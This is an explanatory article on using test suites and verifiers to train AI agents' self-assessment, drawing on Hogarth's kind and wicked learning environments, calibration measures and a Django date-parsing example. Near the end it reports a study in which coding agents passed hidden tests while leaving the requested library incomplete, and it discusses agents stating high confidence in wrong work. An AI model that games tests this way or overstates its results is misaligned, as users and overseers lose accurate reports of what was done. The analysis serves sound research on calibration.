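# Test suites and verifiers as kind or wicked feedback for training AI self-assessment

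## Self-assessment, calibration and automated grading

Self-assessment is an AI model's own judgement of whether its work is correct or complete. It can be expressed in words ("all done") or as a number ("90% sure"). It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. The person who set the task rarely reads everything the agent did. Someone who receives fifty finished tasks a day would like to check the ones the agent is unsure about and accept the rest, but that only works if the agent reports low confidence in the work that is wrong.

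Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately if they have a record of how its past work turned out. People are too slow and expensive to supply that record for millions of attempts, so developers use a verifier, or grader, which is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output. This decision is called the verdict. Unit tests, the most familiar kind of verifier, are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Other verifiers compare a final answer with an answer key, check a formal proof, or use a language model as a judge. Verdicts are usually correct, and most of the difficulty in training self-assessment comes from the wrong ones.

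### A date-parsing bug

A coding agent might receive Jensen's bug report, *django.utils.http.parse_http_date two digit year check is incorrect*, about how Django, an open-source framework for building websites, reads dates. One old format for dates on the web has a two-digit year, as in 31-Dec-69, so the software that reads it has to choose the century. Under the internet standard, a date that would be more than 50 years in the future means the most recent past year with the same last two digits. Django instead read 00 to 69 as 2000 to 2069 and 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999, whatever the current year.

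Say the year is 2017. The agent moves the cutoff from 70 to 50 and reports "fixed, 90% sure". The new code reads 69 as 1969, which is right, since 2069 is 52 years away. But it also reads 60 as 1960, while the old code correctly followed the rule and gave 2060, which is only 43 years away. A human made the same change in the first patch in Django's tracker, and a reviewer rejected it because the cutoff has to move with the current year.

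Hidden tests then grade the agent's patch, as in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public Python projects. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, plus regression tests, which check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test. SWE-bench also includes date parsing, and *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) lists the regression tests for it in one Django task.

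So there are three separate facts about the patch, and they are easy to confuse:

- whether it is correct, meaning that it follows the standard for every date;
- whether it passes the hidden tests;
- what the agent reports about it.

A patch's correctness, its test result and the agent's confidence in it can occur in any combination. For example, an agent can be 90% confident in an incorrect patch that may well pass the tests. Agents readily give such estimates. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), for instance, agents put the chance of success on one task at 72% before any code was written and at 78% midway through.

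Researchers often equate correctness with passing, which is understandable because nobody can observe correctness directly. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats the agent's real ability to fix an issue as a hidden quantity and takes a pass on the project's full test suite as the nearest thing to ground truth. It also finds that whether the agent submitted a patch at all does not track passing. Work on confidence tends to make the same substitution. In *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) measure a model's calibration against correctness "determined by a verifier". This is mostly harmless for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, but it needs more care for code.

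### Training on pass and fail

The standard way to train on verdicts is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer, with a function that checks the output. For a coding task the procedure runs as follows:

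1. The model writes several attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16 answers per question and graded competition code against predefined test cases. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. One of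 DeepSeek's training runs used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers, so the grader has to be automatic.

This calculation doesn't include the agent's "90% sure", so two attempts with identical code get the same reward even if one reports 90% and the other 40%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a pass/fail reward treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer and penalizes "I don't know" as much as a mistake, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Fan, Gao and colleagues write in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) that nothing in the objective "pushes a confident error down".

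GRPO applies one advantage to every word of an attempt, so when a patch passes, a stated confidence of "90%" after it is reinforced along with the code. But the number comes after the patch and cannot change whether the patch passes, so these updates should cancel out over many attempts. Stated confidence may still drift as the rest of the model changes, and no part of the reward corrects it. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, adds a correction by penalizing the distance between stated confidence and outcome.

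### Measuring stated confidence

Stated confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct work from incorrect work, whatever its average level. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

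The literature mostly uses three measures, and all three can be computed from ten invented forecasts. Suppose an agent has written ten patches, and six are known for certain to be correct. The table gives three sets of confidence reports for these patches, labelled A, B and C.

| Patch | Correct? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
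| 4 | yes | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | no | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 60% | 85% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Lower is better. In set A, each of the four correct patches at 90% adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and the incorrect one at 90% adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The two correct patches at 60% add 0.16 each, and the three incorrect ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25 over ten patches, so the Brier score is 0.225.

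Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it by sorting forecasts into equal-width bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts. In set A, 80% of the patches given 90% confidence were correct, a gap of 0.10, and 40% of those given 60% confidence were correct, a gap of 0.20. Each bin holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.15.

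AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four incorrect patches make 24 pairs. In set A, the correct patch has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the incorrect patch has higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore $(12+5)/24 = 0.71$, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level.

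| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | **0.225** | 0.240 | 0.291 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | **0.00** | 0.37 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 | **1.00** |

A different set is best on each measure. Set B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patch to check. Set C ranks every correct patch above every incorrect one, but it gives 85% to patches that are all wrong. Set A has the best (lowest) Brier score because that score combines calibration and separation. Stating the average success rate every time, as in B, gives a score of 0.24. Set A lowers this by 0.04 by separating a group that is 80% correct from one that is 40% correct, but adds 0.025 by stating the wrong probabilities for those groups. Set C's separation removes the whole 0.24, but its miscalibration adds 0.29.

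C's fault is easier to repair than B's. Anyone who knows how the patches turned out can relabel C's 95% as "correct" and its 85% as "incorrect" and get perfect forecasts, but no relabelling helps B. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Pavlenko and colleagues note. The figure of 0.37 for C assumes ten bins. With five, the 85% and 95% forecasts fall in the same bin, and the ECE drops to 0.31 although no forecast has changed.

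Real models show the same disagreement. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary RLVR on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it answered 63% of them correctly. They then measured its confidence in several ways. When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the ECE was 0.37, the Brier score 0.37 and the AUROC 0.50, the same scores it would get by saying 100% every time. The average probability the model gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of only 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10. The probe's ECE was much better than that of the word probabilities, but the word probabilities are more useful for choosing which answers to recheck because their AUROC is higher.

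*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that an agent's AUROC over many tasks can be high simply because its confidence is higher on easy tasks. An agent might give 90% confidence to its patches for easy date bugs and 40% to its patches for harder database bugs, score well, and still be unable to tell a good date patch from a bad one.

### When the verdict is wrong

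All of these measures need outcomes, and in training the outcomes are verdicts. A verdict can be wrong in two directions.

In a false positive, the verifier accepts incorrect work. Suppose the hidden tests for the date bug, still as of 2017, check only that 69 gives 1969, 94 gives 1994 and 00 gives 2000. The old code fails on 69. The agent's patch, with its cutoff at 50, passes all three tests but misreads every year from 50 to 67.

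A false negative rejects correct work, and the real test suite contains a good example. The test in Django's *Fixed #28690 -- Fixed handling of two-digit years in parse_http_date()*, the change that closed the ticket, sets the clock to 6 November 2019 and passes only if 31-Dec-69 comes out as 2069. That date is 50 years and about eight weeks ahead. Read strictly, the standard calls for 1969, so a patch that counts to the day would fail. (On the same reading Django's own fix, which compares only the years, is slightly wrong, and its tests accept it.)

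*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect work that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct work that it rejects. A user would most like to know how much of the accepted work is wrong, which these rates alone don't determine because it also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose tests accept every correct patch and half of the incorrect ones. If an agent gets 90 of 100 easy bugs right, 95 patches pass and 5 of those are wrong. If it gets 10 of 100 hard bugs right, 55 pass and 45 of those are wrong.

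If the agent is then trained to state the chance that its work will pass, it should learn to say 55% on the hard bugs. It would be perfectly calibrated against the tests, even though only one patch in ten would be correct. More practice against the same tests would not help, because the agent would already be predicting their results as well as anyone could. Psychologists who study a similar problem in human judgement distinguish kind learning environments, whose feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, whose feedback is missing or misleading. What must a grader be like for practice against it to produce self-assessment that people can trust?

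## Kind and wicked learning environments in human judgement

Robin Hogarth, who studied how people make decisions, introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. His main example, taken from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, was a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was known for spotting typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts, and the patients he picked out did go on to develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, and Thomas called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the New York cook notorious for spreading the disease.

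*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) restates the book's definition of a kind environment, in which feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the judgement or action it bears on. The physician's environment was wicked, although he got plenty of feedback. His patients fell ill or stayed well within weeks, and there was little doubt which. Feedback can therefore be frequent, fairly prompt and unambiguous and still lead someone to a false conclusion.

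### Learning in one setting, predicting in another

Hogarth and colleagues think the main difficulty in human judgement is that people learn in one setting and use what they learned in another. In their view, the ordinary picture of statistical inference, in which someone uses a random sample to estimate something about a population, leaves this out. They call the two settings the learning setting, L, and the target setting, T, and distinguish six ways in which the information in the two can be related. Their running example is a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their job performance and now has to predict how new applicants will perform.

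| Case | Relation of L to T | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | L and T match fully | Test scores predict performance perfectly, for past and new applicants alike |
| B | L and T match up to random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly, but past and new applicants do not differ in any systematic way |
| C | L is a subset of T, so some data are missing | The manager has performance records only for people who scored above 10, because the firm hired nobody else |
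| D | T is a subset of L | A local university has lowered its admission standards and the best candidates no longer apply, but the manager does not know this |
| E | L and T overlap only partly, for systematic reasons | The people hired get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance |
| F | L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance |

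Cases A and B are kind and the other four are wicked. B and E both involve a partial match, but the mismatch in B comes from chance alone, while in E something pushes the results in one direction. Case E also covers a manager who has the problems of C and D at once.

Case D is the least obvious of the wicked cases, since the manager has already seen people like everyone who now applies. If scores still relate to performance as they used to, the manager can still make a sensible prediction for each candidate. But the manager will probably misjudge the group as a whole, expecting this year's hires to be as good as last year's.

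The 2015 definition depends on how well feedback fits its later use, so the same records can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. Records of people who scored above 10 are a fair guide to the next applicant with a score of 14 but may mislead about one with a score of 6. The typhoid physician's predictions were perfectly calibrated, and his record was an excellent guide to what would happen to the next patient whose tongue he felt. But his predictions would have failed for patients he left alone, and he was wrong about why they came true. Hogarth and colleagues put self-fulfilling prophecies like his in case E.

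People usually assume that the two settings match. Hogarth and colleagues suggest several reasons: a rough sense of direction is often enough for a judgement, the assumption takes little effort, and even someone who knows that data are missing may have no good way to correct for them. *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2016) adds that much learning from experience is tacit, so people seldom examine the conditions in which they learned. A changing environment is usually wicked because the two settings stop matching, but it can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as with the seasons.

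### How acting on a judgement hides the evidence against it

Several of these mismatches arise because people act on their judgements. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people have great confidence in judgements that research had shown to be poor. They start from the fact that people often make a judgement to choose between actions, then use the outcome to check it. But people may never see how the action they rejected would have turned out. They also find it hard to look for information that could prove them wrong. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback.

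Suppose 60 of 100 job applicants could do the job unaided, and a manager hires the 20 who make the best impression in an interview. The interview doesn't predict performance, so only 12 of the 20 could do the job unaided, the same share as among all applicants. The firm then gives every new employee a good mentor, who helps four of the other eight succeed. The manager sees 16 successes out of 20 and concludes that the interview works.

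Of the 80 people the manager turned away, 64 would have succeeded with the same mentors, which is also 80%. This is evidence against the interview, but the manager never sees it and would not see it after hiring a thousand more people in the same way. A manager who learns to say "80%" about each new employee is well calibrated as long as the mentors stay. The error appears when the manager gives a rejected applicant little chance of success, or moves to a firm without mentors, where the success rate would be 60%.

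Hogarth and colleagues describe other cases in which the missing evidence is skewed in one direction. People see the entrepreneurs who survived but not those who failed, so they overestimate the chance that a new business will succeed. Managers notice when an employee falls short of a task, but rarely learn how much more an employee who finished it could have done. In the "hot stove" effect, a manager drops a new process because the first results were bad, and so never finds out if they were due to chance. When the first results are misleadingly good, the mistake is easier to correct because the manager keeps using the process and sees later results.

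### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasting avoids this problem because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. It also seems to meet the conditions for good judgement that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good, such as firefighting commanders. They mostly agreed, although they had expected not to.

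Their first condition is that the environment must have high validity, meaning that cues a person could observe are stably related to what happens next. A building about to collapse in a fire very likely gives early signs of it. Public information about a company is almost useless for predicting its share price, because the price already reflects it. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain, as in poker, where skilled players find the favourable bets even though they lose many of them. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman thought that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get such feedback on some short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and he expected overconfidence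 as a result.

If this is right, weather forecasters should be well calibrated, and they are. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts since 1965, and forecasters soon learn whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from the service's routine forecasts and from experiments, and concluded that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably, which in meteorology means that they are well calibrated. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments in four of the service's offices. In one, forecasters gave temperature ranges with a stated probability. In another, they gave separate probabilities of rain at a single point and over an area. The third tested how guidance forecasts affected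 the forecasters' probabilities of rain.

*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later analysis of the service's rain forecasts, found them relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Some of that shortfall may come from limits on how predictable the weather is, which feedback cannot remove.

Physicians show something closer to the opposite pattern. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (reprinted in 2009), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians at an outpatient clinic treating patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they had evidently learned a good deal about which patients were more likely to have it. They were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered,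 and they appeared to use the base rate (how common the disease was among such patients) correctly.

The contrast is weak evidence that feedback made the difference, because the two jobs differ in other ways. Forecasters state numerical probabilities every day and can count how often the forecast event happened at each probability, while physicians rarely put a number on a diagnosis. Physicians also act on their judgements, and a patient's recovery after treatment is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, a physician may also give a high probability out of caution. Any of these differences could produce overestimates even if physicians learned the true diagnosis the next day.

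Comparing the same people on different tasks is more informative. Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters do better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasts of hail, and that auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A 1992 review they discuss lists nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. Differences in talent or training cannot easily explain why one person is good at some tasks and poor at others. But the tasks may differ in both validity and feedback, so these comparisons do not show which matters more.

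### Calibration training in the laboratory

In the laboratory, researchers can change only the feedback. Without training, most people are overconfident. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that ordinary people answering general questions are typically right about 60% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, about 75% when they say 90%, and about 80% when they say they are certain. Overconfidence is common even when people know almost nothing. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes one of a series of experiments, in which people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Only 53% of the judgements were correct, hardly better than guessing. Across the series, people were 65% to 70% confident when they were right about half the time.

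Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to improve people's probability assessments through intensive practice. Their subjects completed 11 sessions of 200 assessments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of all the subjects used probabilities well without any training.

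Such quick learning suggests that the lesson was simple. After 200 answers, a person can see that the answers they were 90% confident in were right 75% of the time, and can start saying "75%" instead. One table of results is enough to show this, so ten more sessions add little. The same kind of relabelling would have repaired forecast set C in the previous section.

It would also explain why the training transferred so poorly. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Someone who learns from hard questions to lower every confidence estimate by 15 points will do worse on easy questions, where the original estimates were already too low. In Hogarth's terms, the feedback was kind for further questions of the same difficulty but wicked for others. Still, the modest transfer to some tasks suggests that subjects also learned something more general about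 using the probability scale.

These experiments support only part of the claim that calibration needs frequent, prompt and unambiguous feedback. The feedback was unambiguous, but people received it only after each set of 200 answers, and the first round produced nearly all the improvement. Seeing their stated confidence compared with their results seems to have helped them, and physicians seldom see that comparison. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this kind of information, which they call performance feedback, with feedback about the task environment, and found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

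There is also a theoretical reason to want feedback between judgements. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten neighbouring farms a 70% chance of a good harvest, and all ten harvests depend on whether one storm arrives. Either every farm will have a good harvest or none will, so the observed frequency will be 100% or 0%. The forecaster may have been reasonable and still know in advance that the forecasts will look miscalibrated. If the forecaster had learned the first farm's result before making the second forecast, the other nine forecasts would have been 100% or 0%, and all of them right.

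Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, state the general result that people who know the outcomes of all earlier events each time they make an assessment should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect calibration on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. The result concerns what people should expect given their own beliefs and does not guarantee that they will be calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the widespread findings of overconfidence were valid, and thought that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced.

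### Is a kind environment necessary or sufficient?

People can judge accurately without a kind environment, so Hogarth and colleagues' claim that one is necessary is too strong if taken literally. The typhoid physician's forecasts were accurate, although his environment is the standard example of a wicked one. People can also become better calibrated with no feedback at all. Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence by asking people to list reasons for and against each possible answer before they chose one and stated their confidence. Hogarth and colleagues also note that some simple rules predict well by relying on what the learning setting (L) and the target setting (T) have in common. One such rule, picking the option whose name you recognize, works when options with familiar names tend to have more of the quality being judged.

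The claim is more plausible if it is limited to intuitions that people form from experience alone and then apply to the whole target setting. If the experience leaves out or distorts part of that setting, nothing in the experience will correct the error. A manager who relies on a feeling for good candidates has no warning that low scorers are missing from that experience, whereas one who reasons explicitly about the gap can at least say "I don't know".

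A kind environment is not sufficient for accurate judgement. Hogarth and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the person, who might, for instance, add quantities that should be multiplied. But they have evidence that a kind environment helps considerably. People who watched the outcomes of random processes one after another in Hogarth and Soyer's experiments gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong, and were confident in those answers.

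As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no validity. His feeling of knowing each candidate stayed just as strong, and he named it the illusion of validity. The feedback was accurate, but it came as a statistic about many candidates, while the feeling was about the one in front of him. Stronger incentives may not help much either, since Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that higher payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

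Kahneman and Klein conclude that feeling confident is an unreliable sign that a judgement is right. Confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so several weak reports that repeat each other can make a person very certain. Kahneman and Klein advise looking instead at the validity of the environment and at the judge's history of learning in it. Stated confidence can become trustworthy, as it has for weather forecasters, but they have spent years attaching probabilities to their forecasts and seeing the results.

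Kindness and validity are also separate. Predicting the tosses of a fair coin is case B with only noise. The forecaster gets perfect feedback and the coin behaves the same tomorrow as today, but the best possible forecast is still 50% every time.

For this reason, Hogarth and colleagues accept that people can predict worse after learning in a very noisy kind environment than in a wicked one. To see when this happens, suppose, with invented figures, that equal numbers of high and low scorers apply for a job. In the noisy version of case B, 55% of high scorers and 45% of low scorers succeed, and the manager has records for both groups. In case C, 95% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers would succeed, but the manager has only ever seen high scorers. If a share $p$ of a group succeeds and the manager gives everyone in it a probability $f$ of success, the group's expected Brier score is $p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$.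 The first term reflects how unpredictable individuals are, and the second reflects miscalibration.

| Environment | Forecast for high scorers | Forecast for low scorers | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, very noisy | 55% | 45% | 0.248 |
| C, manager guesses that low scorers do much worse | 95% | 30% | **0.089** |
| C, manager assumes that low scorers do equally well | 95% | 95% | 0.430 |

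In case B the manager is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are nearly useless, since forecasting 50% for everyone would score 0.250. In case C, a manager who makes a rough guess about the unseen group does far better, even though the guess is 20 points too high. But a manager who assumes that the two settings match, as people usually do, does far worse than in case B. The outcome in the wicked environment depends on a guess that the manager cannot check against the records.

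More experience reduces only the noise. In case B, a success rate estimated from 100 past applicants in a group will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one estimated from 10,000 by about half a point. In case C, the manager could see 10,000 high scorers and still have no record of how any low scorer performed.

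## What would make an automated grader kind

Programmers value unit tests for their feedback. A software developer's blog post, *Kind and Wicked* (2024), borrows Hogarth's terms and argues that unit tests make a programmer's environment kinder, because they set clear expectations for each piece of code and give fast, accurate feedback on it. The same reasoning can be applied to a model that practises against tests:

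1. Tests run on every attempt, so feedback is frequent.
2. They finish within minutes, so it is prompt.
3. They return pass or fail, so it is unambiguous.

If training also rewards accurate confidence, as RLCR does, the model should then learn well-calibrated self-assessment.

For most tasks that have tests, feedback is frequent and prompt. A weather forecaster would need many lifetimes to collect the 5.3 million verdicts of DeepSeek's training run. Speed is more of a problem for agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which tries to predict an agent's reward before the agent finishes, describes running the tests as an important bottleneck in training. But slow tests mainly make training expensive. A person who gets feedback a month late may have forgotten why they were confident, whereas training software stores the whole attempt and can match a late verdict to the exact confidence the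 model stated.

The need for speed limits which outcomes developers can use. Some faults in a patch take months to appear, for instance when the patch makes the next change to the program harder. A grader that has to return a result within minutes misses these.

### Clear verdicts that are ambiguous evidence

A pass is easy to read but can still be an ambiguous sign that the work is correct, even for formal proofs, which have the strictest graders. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that somebody translated the original problem into that statement correctly.

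Suppose the problem is to show that if $x^2 < 4$, then $x < 2$, and the translator types −4 instead of 4. No real number has a square below −4, so the statement is vacuously true and a trivial proof passes. A model that reports "99% sure I proved it" is right about the formal statement but wrong about the original problem. If the translator instead reverses both inequality signs, the statement is false, since $x = -3$ is a counterexample, and no proof can pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found both vacuous and unprovable statements.

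Vague instructions with strict tests are harder to judge. Suppose an issue asks for "a way to export the table", and the hidden tests call a function named `export_csv`. If an agent picks at random among five equally natural names, it will pass one time in five and learn to report 20% confidence. That is far too low if the user would be happy with any of the names. But if the user's other software already calls `export_csv`, the other four versions are useless to the user, and 20% is correct. The agent can't tell these situations apart from the verdicts, which are the same in both.

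Real training data contain many such tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes instructions of only a few words, instructions that refer to private Slack discussions, and tests that require the output to contain a typing error. As in SWE-bench, the tasks come from real changes to public software, and the human fix passes the tests, so a passing patch always exists. But an agent may have no way to work out what that patch is.

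When the team sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them, low-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. Repeated failure is therefore poor evidence that a task is hard. A model that learns to predict the grader's verdicts will assign low confidence to patches for broken tasks, even patches that follow the instructions exactly.

Another problem with long tasks is that one verdict at the end covers everything the agent claimed. Suppose an agent works for several hours and reports ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, and passes only if all ten are true. The chance of a pass is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. After a fail, the chance that any particular claim is false rises from 5% to only $0.05/0.40$, or about 12%, and the verdict doesn't identify which claims are false.

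Training over many tasks can partly untangle this, because some kinds of claim will accompany failure more often than others. But this only works for claims whose truth affects the verdict. If the agent writes "I also updated the documentation" and no test checks the documentation, the verdicts will contain no information about whether it did, however many there are.

Sparse feedback also makes the work itself harder to learn. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that when rewards for individual steps are sparse and hard to verify, reinforcement learning on long tasks tends to stall or collapse. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which sets agents a series of programming steps that build on their own earlier code, gives each step its own verifier, and most of these also re-test earlier behaviour. This narrows down where a fault is, but a step still has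 to pass every check to earn its reward. In steps that ask for faster code, the reward is

$$r_k = c \cdot v,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct and $v$ is 1 if the speedup beats a threshold. A reward of 0 could mean that the code is wrong or just that it is too slow.

Pass or fail is also a crude description of how real work turns out. The Qwen team had a model label conversations between users and a coding assistant, and it rated 58% as partial successes, 33% as full successes and 9% as failures. An agent graded only pass or fail in training gets no practice at saying which part of a job is unfinished.

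### The missing premise

Practice against a grader could produce misleading self-assessment even if the grader made no mistakes about anything it checks. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that what developers grade in training matches what users will rely on.

Hogarth and colleagues note that every such judgement has a reference class (the group of cases it refers to), and that changing the class can change the conclusion. An agent's "90% sure" could refer to patches that pass the hidden tests, patches that follow the written standard, or patches that will still satisfy the user next year. Training on verdicts teaches the first meaning, but the user probably has one of the others in mind.

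Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* understandably leaves out this premise too. Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. These cover the first three premises and more, but they concern how well a model learns the task being graded. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to one problem at a time, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. As Wei says, training and testing are then the same thing. The graded solution is the one people will use, so there can be no mismatch between training and use.

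In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) show how much the graded result can differ from the requested one, even when the tests are sound. They asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library, code that other programs can call. Their 222 hidden tests checked the table's behaviour in a browser. A library has nothing to display by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones passed, but could not read them.

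Eleven of those 12 runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In seven of the 11, the demo did some of the library's work, so the library's code for features such as sorting and selecting rows was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In another run, whose demo used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

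The tests correctly showed that the table behaved as it should, but the user had asked for a library. The study covered only two agents and trained neither, so it cannot show how such verdicts would affect self-assessment. But if these runs had been training data, the verdicts would have rewarded "complete, 99% sure" when part of the requested library was missing.

### Graders in the six cases

Hogarth and colleagues wrote about people, so the placements below extend their six cases to automated graders. The learning setting L is the set of attempts that the grader judged in training, with their verdicts. The target setting T is the work for which a user will later read the model's stated confidence.

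| Case | Example | What the model learns about its own work |
|---|---|---|
| A: full match | Tests that cover every input to a small function | When its work is correct |
| B: match up to random error | Flaky tests, which by chance give different verdicts on the same code | When its work is correct, with confidence a little too close to 50% |
| C: L lacks part of T | Tests that skip some inputs, or training tasks chosen because they have tests | Nothing about the missing inputs or tasks |
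| D: T is only part of L | Users hand over a narrower mix of tasks than the model trained on | An average success rate that no longer holds |
| E: partial overlap for systematic reasons | Training raises the pass rate without making the work more correct | Confidence in methods that work only on the grader |
| F: nothing in common | A grader that checks only the format of an answer | When its formatting is correct |

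Case A is possible only for small problems. On any given date, Django's function for two-digit years has 100 possible inputs, so a test could cover them all. The expected answers would also have to be right, and Django's own test arguably gets one century wrong.

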